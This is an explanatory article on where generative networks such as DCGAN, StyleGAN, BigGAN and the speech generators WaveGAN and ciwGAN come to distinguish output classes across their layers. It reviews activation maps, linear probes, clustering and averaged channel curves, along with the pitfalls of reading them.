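# How generative networks form distinct classes across their layers: the evidence from channel activation maps

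## How a generator turns random numbers and a class label into an image

A generative network is a neural network that produces new samples, such as images or sounds, resembling its training data. Its generator takes a list of random numbers, called the latent code, and sometimes a class label ("bedroom", "digit 7"), and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer outputs tens to hundreds of grids of numbers, called channels, units or feature maps. An activation map is a picture of one channel's values for one generated sample. Researchers have drawn these maps at every depth, counted from the latent code towards the output, to try to find out where in the network a bedroom becomes different from a living room, or a vowel from a hiss.

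Most of the detailed work concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Newer studies examine the same question in diffusion models, which build an image over many denoising steps. How much an activation map can reveal depends on what the layers compute and where the class label enters the network.

### One sample, layer by layer

The usual small example is the DCGAN (deep convolutional GAN), which Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) described in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. The version in Inkawhich's *DCGAN Tutorial* (2018), written for the PyTorch library, turns 100 random numbers into a 64×64-pixel colour image.

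| Stage | Channels | Grid | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 100 | 1×1 | 100 |
| Layer 1 | 512 | 4×4 | 8,192 |
| Layer 2 | 256 | 8×8 | 16,384 |
| Layer 3 | 128 | 16×16 | 32,768 |
| Layer 4 | 64 | 32×32 | 65,536 |
| Image | 3 | 64×64 | 12,288 |

One cell at layer 1 corresponds to a 16×16-pixel block in the finished image, so a map from that layer can show roughly where something is, such as the upper left, but not its outline. At layer 4, one cell corresponds to 2×2 pixels.

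The grids grow by transposed convolution. Each input value multiplies a 4×4 grid of learned weights, called a kernel, and the layer adds the result to the output grid. From layer 2 onwards, the layer places the results for neighbouring input values two cells apart and then trims one cell from each edge, so a grid four cells wide becomes (4 − 1) × 2 + 4 − 2 = 8 cells wide. Each pair of input and output channels has its own kernel, about 131,000 in total at layer 2, so each of the 256 channels there can draw on all 512 channels in the layer before. Channels therefore don't carry over from layer to layer, and channel 37 at layer 2 is not a continuation of channel 37 at layer 1.

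Batch normalisation follows each transposed convolution except the last. It shifts and rescales each channel to mean zero and variance one across a batch of samples, then applies a learned scale and shift. A ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero, so a map taken after the ReLU shows slightly and strongly negative values alike as black. The last layer instead uses a tanh function, which squeezes its values into the range from −1 to 1 that the software interprets as colour intensities.

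### Adversarial training

The generator G learns its weights by training against a second network, the discriminator D, which takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. G is trained to produce images that D rates as likely to be real. In the original formulation, training adjusts D's weights to increase the average of log D(x) over real images x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes z, and adjusts G's weights to decrease the same sum. In practice, as Inkawhich explains, G is trained to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, because the original form gives it too weak a signal early on. When there are labels, D evaluates pairs of image and label, so it should count a flawless bedroom labelled "kitchen" as a fake. The generator's score depends only on the finished image, so training does not reward a channel for representing a class, and any channel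 that does so is a by-product.

### Where the label and the latent code enter

Some generators have no label input. For *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) trained one on a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. The random numbers determine which type of room it generates.

The oldest way to supply a label is to join it to the latent code. A label with ten possible values becomes ten numbers, nine zeros and a one, and the DCGAN above would start from 110 numbers instead of 100. Sagong, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *cGANs with Conditional Convolution Layer*, call this approach "fundamentally limited", since only the first layer handles the label. The common alternative is conditional normalisation, which feeds the label to many layers. For a channel with values x, mean μ and standard deviation σ, it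 computes

θ(s) × (x − μ)/σ + δ(s),

where the scale θ and the shift δ depend on the label s. The same two numbers apply at every position of the grid, so the label can turn a whole channel up or down, and with a ReLU behind it a sufficiently negative shift turns the channel off everywhere. In such a network a channel can look different for two classes simply because the label rescaled it at that layer, whatever the layers before it had computed.

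Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, supplied labels this way to a generator covering the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also kept the latent code fixed while blending the scales and shifts of two classes, which produced a series of images changing from a Tibetan terrier into a mushroom.

The latent code, too, can enter once or repeatedly. In the Progressive GAN of *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) it enters once: 512 numbers become 512 channels of 4×4, and everything up to the 1024×1024 image follows from those. (This network normalises across channels at each pixel instead of across a batch, and its "leaky" ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 where a plain ReLU would erase them.)

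StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, works differently. An eight-layer side network first converts the latent code z into another list of 512 numbers, w. The main network starts from a learned 4×4 grid of 512 channels that is identical for every image. After each convolution, a normalisation like the one above uses w to set every channel's scale and shift, but takes the mean and standard deviation from the single sample. The network also adds fresh random noise to every pixel at each layer. An earlier version also fed the code in at the start of the main network, but Karras and colleagues dropped that input when they found that the network no longer benefited from it.

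BigGAN, introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), splits its 120 random numbers into six chunks of 20 when generating 128×128 images. One chunk, joined to a 128-number encoding of the label, produces the first 4×4 grid. Each of the other five chunks, joined to the same encoding, sets the scales and shifts in one of five later blocks of layers.

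### Two meanings of "class"

The output class is the category of the whole generated image, such as "bedroom", while an object class is the category of a region inside it, such as "bed". The two are easy to confuse because objects are evidence about scenes. As Yang and colleagues point out, a sofa and a television are representative of a living room, and a bed and a lamp of a bedroom. But a map that outlines sofas has matched an object class, and it is evidence about the output class only to the extent that sofas are rare in other rooms.

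The difference limits what some experiments can show. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study of single channels in generators, used Progressive GANs that each produce one kind of scene. The study's segmentation software could mark 336 object classes in the generated pictures. But a generator that produces only living rooms has one output class, so examining its layers could not reveal the depth at which living rooms become distinct from bedrooms.

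### Three senses in which a class can be present

A class is visible at a layer if it can be seen in single channels, such as one that is bright for bedrooms and dark for living rooms. It is decodable if a trained model can recover it from all the layer's channels together. The usual model is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of channel values. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes for studying image classifiers. A class is causal at a layer if altering the layer changes the class in the output.

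None of these guarantees the others, except that a channel that cleanly separates two classes is already a probe with a single weight. A class may be spread over so many channels, perhaps hundreds, that it can be detected with a probe but not by eye. A channel may also track a class perfectly even though later layers give it no weight. Bau and colleagues distinguish correlation from cause in the same way, noting that a unit that correlates highly with an object in the picture might still not cause the object to appear.

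### Why the amount of class information need not change with depth

In the DCGAN and the Progressive GAN, the early layers already contain information about the class.

Let Z be everything that enters at the start, R all the values at some layer, X the finished image, and C the output class that some fixed classifier assigns to X. If nothing else enters along the way and the network is deterministic, R is a function of Z and X is a function of R. Since C is a function of X, it is a function of R as well. Anyone who had R could run the remaining layers, look at the picture and name the class. In the notation of information theory, where H(C | R) is the average uncertainty about C that remains once R is known,

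H(C | R) = 0 at every depth.

The layer's information about the class is H(C) − H(C | R), which is then H(C), or log₂(10) = 3.32 bits for ten equally likely classes. Layers 1 and 4 both contain this much information. So does the latent code, although nobody would say that the classes had formed in its 100 random numbers. Bau and colleagues make the same observation about objects and conclude that we should ask how a layer encodes a class, since the information is certainly there.

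A toy example shows what can change instead. Suppose the image is a bedroom when two of the latent numbers, a and b, have the same sign, and a living room when their signs differ. Together a and b carry the full one bit about the class, but neither carries any of it alone, and no cut-off on a weighted sum of the two sorts every case correctly. Suppose a layer then computes the ReLUs of a + b, −a − b, a − b and b − a in four channels. The first two channels add up to |a + b| and the last two to |a − b|. Since |a + b| is larger exactly when the signs agree, a linear probe that subtracts the second total from the first can sort every case correctly. If the next layer computes that difference and applies a ReLU, the resulting channel is positive for bedrooms and zero for living rooms. The class becomes decodable by a linear probe in the first layer and visible in a single channel in the next,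 while the information about it stays at one bit.

Researchers keep the reader simple because a sufficiently powerful one could reproduce the rest of the generator and score perfectly at every depth. In classifiers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* found that linear separability rises steadily with depth. A classifier cannot add information about the class that its input image lacked, so this rise, too, reflects a change in how the class information is represented.

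The argument has conditions, and some of them fail in practice:

- R has to include everything on the way to the output. A single channel can carry much less than 3.32 bits, and so can a layer inside a block that has a bypass around it.
- Normalisation has to use stored averages. If it uses the current batch, as some earlier work did when sampling, a picture depends partly on the other samples in its batch, which Brock and colleagues found to make a drastic difference to their results.
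- C is the class that the picture shows. The label that someone fed in is a slightly different matter, because the generator may draw it badly. If one image in twenty were so garbled that all ten labels remained equally likely, and the rest were clear, the images would carry 0.95 × 3.32 = 3.16 bits about the label. Each layer would carry at least that much, and the amount could only stay level or fall with depth.

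The condition that fails most often is that everything enters at the start.

| Generator | What produces the first 4×4 grid | Class information in that grid |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, Progressive GAN | The whole latent code | All of it |
| Label joined to the code | The whole latent code and the label | All of it |
| Miyato and Koyama's generator | The latent code only | None about the label |
| BigGAN (128×128) | 20 of 120 code numbers and the label | Potentially all about the label |
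| StyleGAN | A learned constant | None |

Sagong and colleagues used a generator of Miyato and Koyama's design that turns 128 random numbers into 1,024 channels of 4×4 values before the label enters. The random numbers are independent of the label, so these channels contain zero bits of information about it. Successive normalisations then bring the label in, and with ten equally frequent scene classes, the information can rise towards 3.32 bits. Because the label enters only after the first grid is formed, the statement "the class appears at this depth" can be literally true of this generator.

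StyleGAN starts from a constant that carries no information about the sample, but after the first normalisation the activations may contain almost everything about it. The normalisation sets the mean of each of the 512 channels to a shift computed from w by a linear formula. Unless the learned formula discards something, one could use these 512 means to solve for the 512 numbers of w, which determine nearly everything in the image. Only the added noise would be missing, and Karras and colleagues found that in faces it affects details such as the placement of hairs but not identity or pose. The later layers do not depend on this copy of w because each receives w directly. A class can therefore be fully decodable at the first layer of a StyleGAN even if changing the scales and shifts there would not turn a bedroom into another kind of scene.

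## Inspecting activation maps by eye, layer by layer

Every layer of a DCGAN contains the full information about the class, so people who inspect its activation maps look for the depth at which that information changes form and single channels start to look different for bedrooms and living rooms. This is easiest to see in a generator with a label input, because one can change the label and keep everything else fixed.

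### Making the maps

1. Switch the trained network to evaluation mode, so that batch normalisation uses its stored averages. Attach a function to each layer that saves the layer's output whenever the network runs (PyTorch calls this a forward hook).
2. Draw one latent code and run the network once for each label with that same code. If the network adds random noise at each layer, reuse the same noise.
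3. For each layer, draw every channel as a small picture on a common grid, one sheet per label, with channel 37 in the same place on every sheet.
4. Repeat with several hundred codes, using the same codes for every label. Average each channel, position by position, over the samples of each class.
5. Subtract one class mean from the other and draw the result, with the colours centred on zero so that the direction of the difference stays visible.

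The earliest layers can be used to check the recording. In Miyato and Koyama's generator, the label enters only after the first 4×4 grid, so the difference map for that grid should be blank. If it isn't, something other than the label changed between the runs. In generators that take the label and latent code together as input, the first layer adds a weighted sum of the label numbers to a weighted sum of the code numbers. Changing the label then adds the same pattern for every code, at least before the ReLU, so a single pair of runs gives the exact difference map.

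If a generator has no label input, one cannot change the class while holding the latent code fixed. Instead, one has to sort the generated images with a classifier and average the activation maps within each group. The generator that Yang and colleagues trained on mixed rooms would require this approach.

Averaging also blurs. If the bed stands on the left in one sample and on the right in the next, a channel that outlines beds sharply in every picture can have a nearly flat class mean. Averaging each map over its positions first gives one number per channel and sample, which no longer depends on where the bed is. (Averaging over channels after the ReLU, as Beguš and Zhou, in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of CNNs trained on raw speech*, do, keeps the position and loses track of the channel.)

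### Colour scales and standardised differences

A difference between class means is hard to judge without the spread of the samples around them. Dividing by the standard deviation within a class gives the standardised difference:

d = (mean for class A − mean for class B) / standard deviation.

| Channel | Mean, class A | Mean, class B | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
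| Weak | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Faint but consistent | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 4.0 |

If the values follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the means sorts 84% of samples correctly with the strong channel and 52% with the weak one, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Plotting software commonly stretches each picture's colour scale to span that picture's lowest and highest values. A strong channel's difference map might run from 0 to 0.4 and a weak channel's from 0 to 0.02, yet the two can look alike after stretching. Stretching can also hide a real difference. If a strong channel's mean map has the same shape for both classes and only its level drops from 0.9 to 0.5, separate scales make the two maps look identical.

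Using one scale for the whole layer prevents both errors, but it makes the faint channel look black, even though that channel separates the classes best of the three. Plotting d itself on one scale for all layers avoids this problem too, but requires enough samples. With 100 independent samples per class, d varies by about 0.14 by chance, so a d of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

### Before or after the ReLU

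He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Class Conditional GANs with Channel Awareness*, worked out what the ReLU removes in BigGAN. If the conditional normalisation has a positive scale θ and a shift δ, the ReLU erases every normalised value x below

t = −δ/θ.

Suppose θ is 1 for two classes, but δ is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The cut-off t is then −1 for A and 1 for B, and if x follows a bell curve, about 84% of positions stay above zero after the ReLU for A and 16% for B. Before the ReLU, the two maps have the same pattern at different brightness. After it, A's map shows a broad shape and B's shows a few spots, so a viewer could easily conclude that the channel draws different things for the two classes. Saving the values before the normalisation, before the ReLU and after the ReLU shows which step produced the contrast.

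He and colleagues also used t to rank channels. They held the label fixed, averaged t over many latent codes, and put the channels with the lowest average first, since these pass on the most. They found that similar classes, such as two dog breeds, share many of their top 100 channels, while cars share almost none with dogs or birds. This is evidence of class-specific channels, but t comes only from the scale and shift, so it doesn't show where in the picture a channel is active.

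Inspecting activation maps also requires a decision about how to treat negative values. For a network that encodes images of neurons, *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes choosing class-specific channels by the absolute value of their mean activation over the image, because one channel can carry opposite concepts in its positive and negative values. This method can select strongly negative channels, but it doesn't distinguish a mean of −0.8 from one of 0.8.

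### Enlarging small grids

To compare layers, researchers usually enlarge all maps to one size. In *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation*, Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn (2021) enlarged the maps of a StyleGAN2 (a revised StyleGAN) to the size of the largest and stacked them, which gives every pixel one long list of channel values. In *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Xu and Zheng (2021) built a similar stack to decode object classes.

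Enlarging an activation map adds no detail. When a 4×4 grid grows to 512×512, each original number covers 128×128 pixels. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, turns these blocks into smooth blobs with contours that the network never computed. Bau and colleagues thresholded their enlarged maps to match them to labelled objects, and at low resolution the resulting outlines depend heavily on the interpolation. Drawing the plain blocks beside the smooth version makes the effect of interpolation obvious.

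The enlarged block is also smaller than the area the cell can affect. Each transposed convolution in the DCGAN spreads a patch w cells wide over (w − 1) × 2 + 4 cells. A single inner cell at layer 1 therefore affects a patch 4, then 10, then 22 cells wide in the following layers, and finally 46 of the image's 64 pixels across, while its enlarged block is only 16 pixels wide. *Generative Fields* (2025) calls this region the generative field and traces it for the 8×8, 32×32 and 128×128 maps of StyleGAN2. A bright cell in an early map does not necessarily mean that the object lies exactly under it.

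### Which channels to show

Even the small DCGAN yields 960 maps per label, and published figures show only a fraction of them. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of a diffusion model, examines the first 30 channels of one layer to keep the manual work feasible. Because channel numbers are arbitrary, taking the first 30 doesn't favour impressive channels, but it can easily miss the few that matter.

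Picking the channels with the largest class difference can make classes look distinct when they aren't. If a layer has 512 independent channels, none of which distinguishes the classes, and one samples 20 images per class, the largest Cohen's d among the channels will still be about 1. Choosing channels on half of the latent codes and displaying their maps for the other half avoids this problem. If the channels are sorted, the order must be the same for every class so that the viewer compares the same channels.

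### Grouping positions by their values across channels

A pattern spread over many channels is hard to find by looking at the maps one at a time. Clustering combines a layer's maps into one picture per sample. Each position in the grid has a list of values, one per channel, and the k-means algorithm sorts these lists into K groups. It starts with K centres, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned lists, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each position then gets the colour of its group.

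*Editing in Style* (Collins, Bala and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of picture for StyleGAN and the Progressive GAN. It adapted *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018), which split the activations of image classifiers into a chosen number of heat maps. For the generators, Collins, Bala and colleagues recorded activations from 200 samples, normalised every channel to mean zero and variance one, and used spherical k-means, which compares the direction of vectors and ignores their magnitude. Each position in each sample gives one vector, so a 32×32 layer gives 200 × 32 × 32 = 204,800 vectors.

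At that resolution, the groups matched eyes, noses and mouths in faces, and beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. The algorithm did not receive the position of a list or the image it came from. Position could still have helped with the faces, since they are aligned and a channel that only marks "upper middle" would pick out the eyes. The bedroom results are more convincing because the bedrooms are not aligned.

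Collins and colleagues chose the layer and the number of groups by looking at the results, named the groups by hand, and merged groups that covered the same part. Their finding that the first 32×32 layer is the "most semantic" is therefore a visual judgement. The colours are also arbitrary at each layer, so a region that is red in one layer and blue in the next may not have changed.

They also gave a way back from groups to channels. The contribution of channel c to group k is

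M(k, c) = (sum of the channel's squared values at positions in group k) / (number of positions in all samples).

When a channel has variance one, its contributions to all the groups add up to 1. Larger groups receive more because they cover more positions. If a group covers 60% of the positions, a channel with no preference contributes 0.6 to it, so a fair reading compares each contribution with the group's share of the area.

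Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Generator Knows What Discriminator Should Learn in Unconditional GANs*, applied k-means with six groups to each layer of StyleGAN2. The early maps showed roughly where the object was, and later ones separated its parts, such as cats' ears. The groups followed meaning more than appearance, with hair of different colours falling into the same group, until the last map, where they followed low-level features. Lee and colleagues also found that 32×32 maps from early in training already captured the coarse shape and location of objects.

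They then trained the discriminator to predict the generator's maps from the finished image. On cat pictures, this lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of the gap between generated and real images, from 7.98 to 7.57 with the 8×8 map as the target and to 5.28 with the 64×64 map. So the maps contain information useful for training. The larger improvement with the later map doesn't show that it is richer in meaning, since it also has 64 times as many positions to learn from.

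Most of these generators have a single output class, so the groups are object parts. To see where output classes separate, one would cluster samples from several classes together and compare the area each group covers in each class.

Even then, k-means can miss a difference that is easy to see in a single map. If one of 512 normalised, independent channels differs between two classes by two standard deviations, that shift adds 4 to the squared distance between two lists from different classes, while ordinary variation in the other 511 channels adds about 1,022. K-means will therefore group the lists by whatever else varies.

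### Recent maps of generators, and what their authors concluded

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) mapped the contributions of three filters in each layer of a six-layer DCGAN trained on faces. They switched filters off in many combinations and recorded each filter's average effect on every output pixel, so even a first-layer filter has a map at full image size. Early filters contributed to larger facial features and later ones to edges and textures. Dixit and colleagues call this an inversion of the order in classifiers. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) shows the usual order in 16 filters from each of eight layers of a retinal-scan classifier. Edges and tissue boundaries dominate the first two layers, and sparse, localised responses dominate the last two.

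The inversion agrees with what Lee and colleagues saw in their clusters. But Dixit and colleagues show only a few selected filters out of 1,987 and normalise them for display, so the figure is better evidence about shapes than about strengths. The last three filters produce red, green and blue because the final layer is designed to output the three colour channels.

*Visualize and Paint GAN Activations* (Herdt and Maass, 2024) studied generators of tissue images, animals and churches. Herdt and Maass took the list of channel values at one position of a hidden layer, copied it to every position, and ran the remaining layers to produce an image. Some lists produced a continuous texture such as fur. Others, such as those for eyes, produced stretched features and had to be placed in small blocks, two or three cells wide, with the original activations left between the blocks. In the tissue generators,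 the lists corresponded to kinds of cell nuclei and to whole tissue types, and they also seemed to encode the stain used on the slide. Herdt and Maass concluded that hidden activations correspond to recognisable structures. They cautioned that in StyleGAN2 the image also depends on the code that later layers receive, so the same list can look different in different samples.

Other recent work sorts whole samples by class without drawing channel maps. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) uses t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together, to plot each layer's 512-number embedding of an image as a point on a plane, coloured by label. At layer 8, the three artistic styles form separate clusters. The paper concludes that individual layers are organised by class. *Bridging the genotype-phenotype gap with generative artificial intelligence*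 (2025), which uses retinal and rice images, instead changes the code at one generator layer at a time.

*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) examines every block of a generator trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The generator uses transformer blocks, which exchange information between all positions of the grid. A mix of the latent code and the label rescales the channels in each block. The paper condenses each block's channels with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of channels that vary most. With ordinary training, the resulting maps hardly changed over the early blocks.

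To test whether those blocks were idle, they removed one block at a time and measured the visible change over 10,000 images. Removing an early block made little difference. They then trained the network with an added task, in which intermediate stages also had to produce images. They blurred these images with noise, most heavily those from the earliest stages, before the discriminator judged them. Structure appeared in the maps much sooner, and the early blocks had the largest effect on the image.

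Hyun and colleagues did not compare the maps class by class, but their result matters for such comparisons because the depth at which a class becomes visible can depend on how the network was trained, even with the same architecture and images. Block 10 in one generator therefore may not correspond to block 10 in another.

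## Averaged activation maps in speech generators

A sound varies only over time, so an activation map in a speech generator is a curve instead of a picture. In *Interpreting Intermediate Convolutional Layers of Generative CNNs Trained on Waveforms*, Beguš and Zhou (2022) averaged all the channels of a layer into one curve and measured it the way phoneticians measure a recording, to find out at which layers vowels, hisses and silences appear.

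Their basic generator is WaveGAN, which adapts the DCGAN to sound. It turns 100 random numbers between −1 and 1 into 16,384 samples, or 1.024 seconds of audio.

| Stage | Channels | Time steps | Length of a step | Fastest vibration a curve can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | 1,024 | 16 | 64 ms | 8 Hz |
| Layer 1 | 512 | 64 | 16 ms | 31 Hz |
| Layer 2 | 256 | 256 | 4 ms | 125 Hz |
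| Layer 3 | 128 | 1,024 | 1 ms | 500 Hz |
| Layer 4 | 64 | 4,096 | 0.25 ms | 2,000 Hz |
| Audio | 1 | 16,384 | 0.06 ms | 8,000 Hz |

A curve needs at least two steps per cycle to show a vibration, which gives the values in the last column. (Beguš and Zhou treat the clip as exactly one second long, which gives 128, 512 and 2,048 Hz for layers 2 to 4.) Adult voices mostly vibrate at about 80 to 300 Hz, so layer 1 can't show that vibration, and layer 2 can show it only for low voices.

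### From many channels to one curve

For a layer with n channels, the averaged curve at time t is

A(t) = (C₁(t) + C₂(t) + … + Cₙ(t)) / n,

where Cᵢ(t) is the value of channel i after the ReLU. Suppose a layer has three channels and four time steps, and the clip is the syllable "spa":

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
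| Channel 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The average across channels has a burst for the [s], a gap for the [p] and a longer stretch for the vowel, although no single channel has that shape. After the ReLU, no value is negative, so channels can't cancel each other within a clip. Before the ReLU, values of 3 and −3 would average to zero.

Beguš and Zhou averaged the maps because they found single channels "highly sporadic", since the same channel could respond to different sounds in two similar clips. In sheets of single maps, they could see little beyond the regular vibration of vowels in layer 4. The average also keeps the time axis of the audio, so one can compare it with the finished sound without a further step such as principal component analysis. Beguš, Zhou and Zhao (2023), in *Encoding of speech in convolutional layers and the brain stem*, later compared this averaging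 to electroencephalography (EEG), which combines the activity of many neurons into one signal over time.

To measure a curve, Beguš and Zhou stretched it to the length of the audio, cut off values above 1, saved it as a sound file and opened it in Praat, a standard phonetics program. They measured the duration, pitch (how fast the vocal folds vibrate), intensity and formants of vowels. Formants are resonances of the vocal tract, and the lowest two largely determine which vowel a listener hears.

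### The trained networks

Beguš (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, had trained the WaveGAN on 5,463 sequences cut from TIMIT, a corpus of spoken English. Of these, 4,930 consisted of [p], [t] or [k] plus a vowel, as at the start of "pit", and 533 had an [s] in front, as in "spit". Without labels, the network learned to produce both kinds of clip and picked up the English pronunciation rule that the puff of air after a [p] is shorter when an [s] comes before the [p].

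The other main network is a ciwGAN (Categorical InfoWaveGAN), which takes a two-number code, (1, 0) or (0, 1), alongside 98 random numbers. Nobody tells the network what the codes mean. An additional Q-network receives the finished audio and estimates which code went in, and the generator's loss includes the term

−λ log Q(c | audio),

where Q is the probability that the Q-network gives to the true code c, and λ sets the weight of the term. The generator can lower this loss by tying each code to an audible difference. Unlike a plain GAN, it therefore has an incentive to form distinct output classes, though still no incentive to form them at any particular layer.

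This network learned from 996 bare and reduplicated forms, such as [ˈpʰɑli] and [pəˈpʰɑli]. Reduplication copies part of a word, and many languages use it as a grammatical marker. The data never paired a bare form with its reduplicated form, yet the network assigned one code to each type. With the code at (5, 0), 98% of clips were bare, and with (0, 5), 87% were reduplicated. The network could also produce [səˈsiji], although the training data contained no reduplicated forms with [s].

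In the terms used for images, bare and reduplicated forms are output classes, as are clips with and without an initial [s]. The hiss, the silence and the vowel are closer to object classes, because each occupies only part of the clip.

### Duration, intensity, pitch and formants

The WaveGAN results come from 25 random clips and the ciwGAN results from 30, which contain 38 voiced stretches. The table gives the correlation r between each averaged curve and the finished audio. A dash means Beguš and Zhou reported no value.

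| Property | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | WaveGAN | – | – | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Intensity | ciwGAN | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Pitch | WaveGAN | – | – | – | 0.53 |
| Pitch | ciwGAN | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| First formant | ciwGAN | – | – | – | −0.38 |
| Second formant | ciwGAN | – | – | – | 0.40 |

In their first preprint, Beguš and Zhou labelled many of these numbers R², which would imply considerably stronger relationships. The journal version reports them as correlations, and the negative value for the first formant fits only that reading. A correlation of 0.53 accounts for 28% of the variation (0.53²), and one of 0.82 accounts for 67%.

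Vowel duration gave the closest match between layer and audio. In the WaveGAN, a vowel's length in layer 4 predicted its length in the audio with an R² of 0.97. At layer 3, vowels, hisses and silences were hard to tell apart in the WaveGAN's ordinary clips, but the ciwGAN already showed vowels and the silences between them clearly. The two networks have the same layers but differ in their data, training objective and number of passes through the data (about 5,114 for the ciwGAN and about 716 for the WaveGAN), so the comparison can't show which difference explains the result.

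Beguš and Zhou conclude that the early layers outline how loud the sound is over time and that later layers add faster vibrations. The numbers for intensity and pitch fit this account. But part of this order is unavoidable, as the table of time steps shows, because a curve with 64 steps can show a rise in loudness but not a 200 Hz vibration. Beguš and Zhou acknowledge this limit and add that the early layers may represent pitch in a more abstract form. A slowed-down copy of the pitch, at half the frequency for example, would still correlate with the original, so the values near zero at layers 1 and 2 count against such a copy.

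Layer 1 already determines the whole clip, as in the DCGAN, so some abstract form of the vibration must exist there. The vibration becomes visible and measurable at layer 3.

Beguš and Zhou also trained a deeper WaveGAN, with nine intermediate layers, on 559,992 recordings of 508 words from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks. Its pitch correlations were 0.15 at layer 6, 0.25 at layer 7, 0.73 at layer 8 and 0.85 at layer 9. They suggest treating each pair of layers as one layer of the smaller network, so that layers 6 and 7 correspond to layer 3. If that is right, these layers have enough time steps to show pitch, and the sampling limit does not explain the jump between layers 7 and 8.

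The results for formants are the least clear. The second formant sometimes lies above the 2,000 Hz that layer 4 can show, which could explain its modest correlation. The first formant lies well below that limit, so its negative correlation must have another cause. Beguš and Zhou note that formants are difficult to measure even in clean human speech.

All these correlations pool measurements from every clip, so they mix differences between clips with changes inside each clip. Beguš, Zhou and Zhao also warn that correlations can arise even in untrained models. They instead chose latent codes that made the generator's output resemble a syllable used in a brain experiment, then averaged the channels of layer 4. They compared the timing of peaks in these averages between networks trained on English and networks trained on Spanish. The training language shifted the peaks in ways similar to the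 differences between English and Spanish speakers' brain stem responses. The study covered eight trained networks, including a replication, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one training run.

### Following one latent variable through the layers

The correlations describe acoustic properties but don't show where clips with an [s] become different from clips without one. To see that, Beguš and Zhou changed one latent variable and held the other 99 fixed.

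Beguš had found the variable by generating clips, marking by hand which ones contained an [s], and fitting regression models that predicted the [s] from the 100 random numbers. Seven variables were the strongest predictors, including number 11. Setting it to −1, the edge of its training range, made [s] only modestly more common. At −15, 87% of clips contained an [s], and at −25, 96% did.

These extreme values probably work because the fully connected layer multiplies each random number by a fixed pattern of weights and adds the results. At −15, variable 11 contributes fifteen times as much as it does at −1, enough to outweigh most of the other variables. But the later layers then receive values far outside the range they handled in training, so the maps may exaggerate or distort what happens in an ordinary clip.

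Beguš and Zhou moved the variable from 5 to −15 in steps of 2 and drew the averaged curve of every layer each time:

- **Layer 1:** Four of the 64 time steps spike, and the spikes grow as the variable falls. The other steps hardly change.
- **Layer 2:** The spikes turn into a more detailed shape where the hiss will be.
- **Layer 3:** The hiss and the vowel become easier to distinguish, and the hiss grows relative to the vowel.
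- **Layer 4:** The hiss, the silence of the stop consonant and the vibration of the vowel are all clear, and their timing matches the audio almost perfectly.

An [s] is therefore visible from layer 1 on. That layer's 16 ms steps are too coarse to reproduce the hiss, but they can show when it occurs and how strong it is.

Changing the variable changes both the layers and the sound, and in that sense the relationship is causal, as Beguš and Zhou describe it. This doesn't show that the four spikes produce the [s]. Testing that would require altering the spikes while leaving the variable alone.

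For reduplication, raising the second number of the ciwGAN's code from 0 to 2 changed one clip from [ˈdɑji] to [dəˈdaj] and then to [təˈtʰɑjə]. At layer 1, a few spikes appeared for the original vowel and the copied one, but less distinctly than for [s]. In later layers these became two vowels, each preceded by a consonant, and the two consonants looked alike. The silence of the consonant was visible at layer 3.

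These curves show where the extra syllable appears, but not how the network makes its consonant match the next one. In the example, the [d] also becomes a [t], so more changes than the number of syllables. Only about half of the clips that went from bare to reduplicated kept the same base word, so part of the difference between two curves may come from a change of word.

### What the average hides

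In the three-channel example, if channel 2 rises from 3 to 6 at step 3 while channel 3 falls from 3 to 0, the average stays at 2. The two clips could contain different vowels, and the next layer could easily distinguish them because it gives each channel its own weights. A flat difference between two averaged curves is therefore weak evidence that a layer treats two classes alike.

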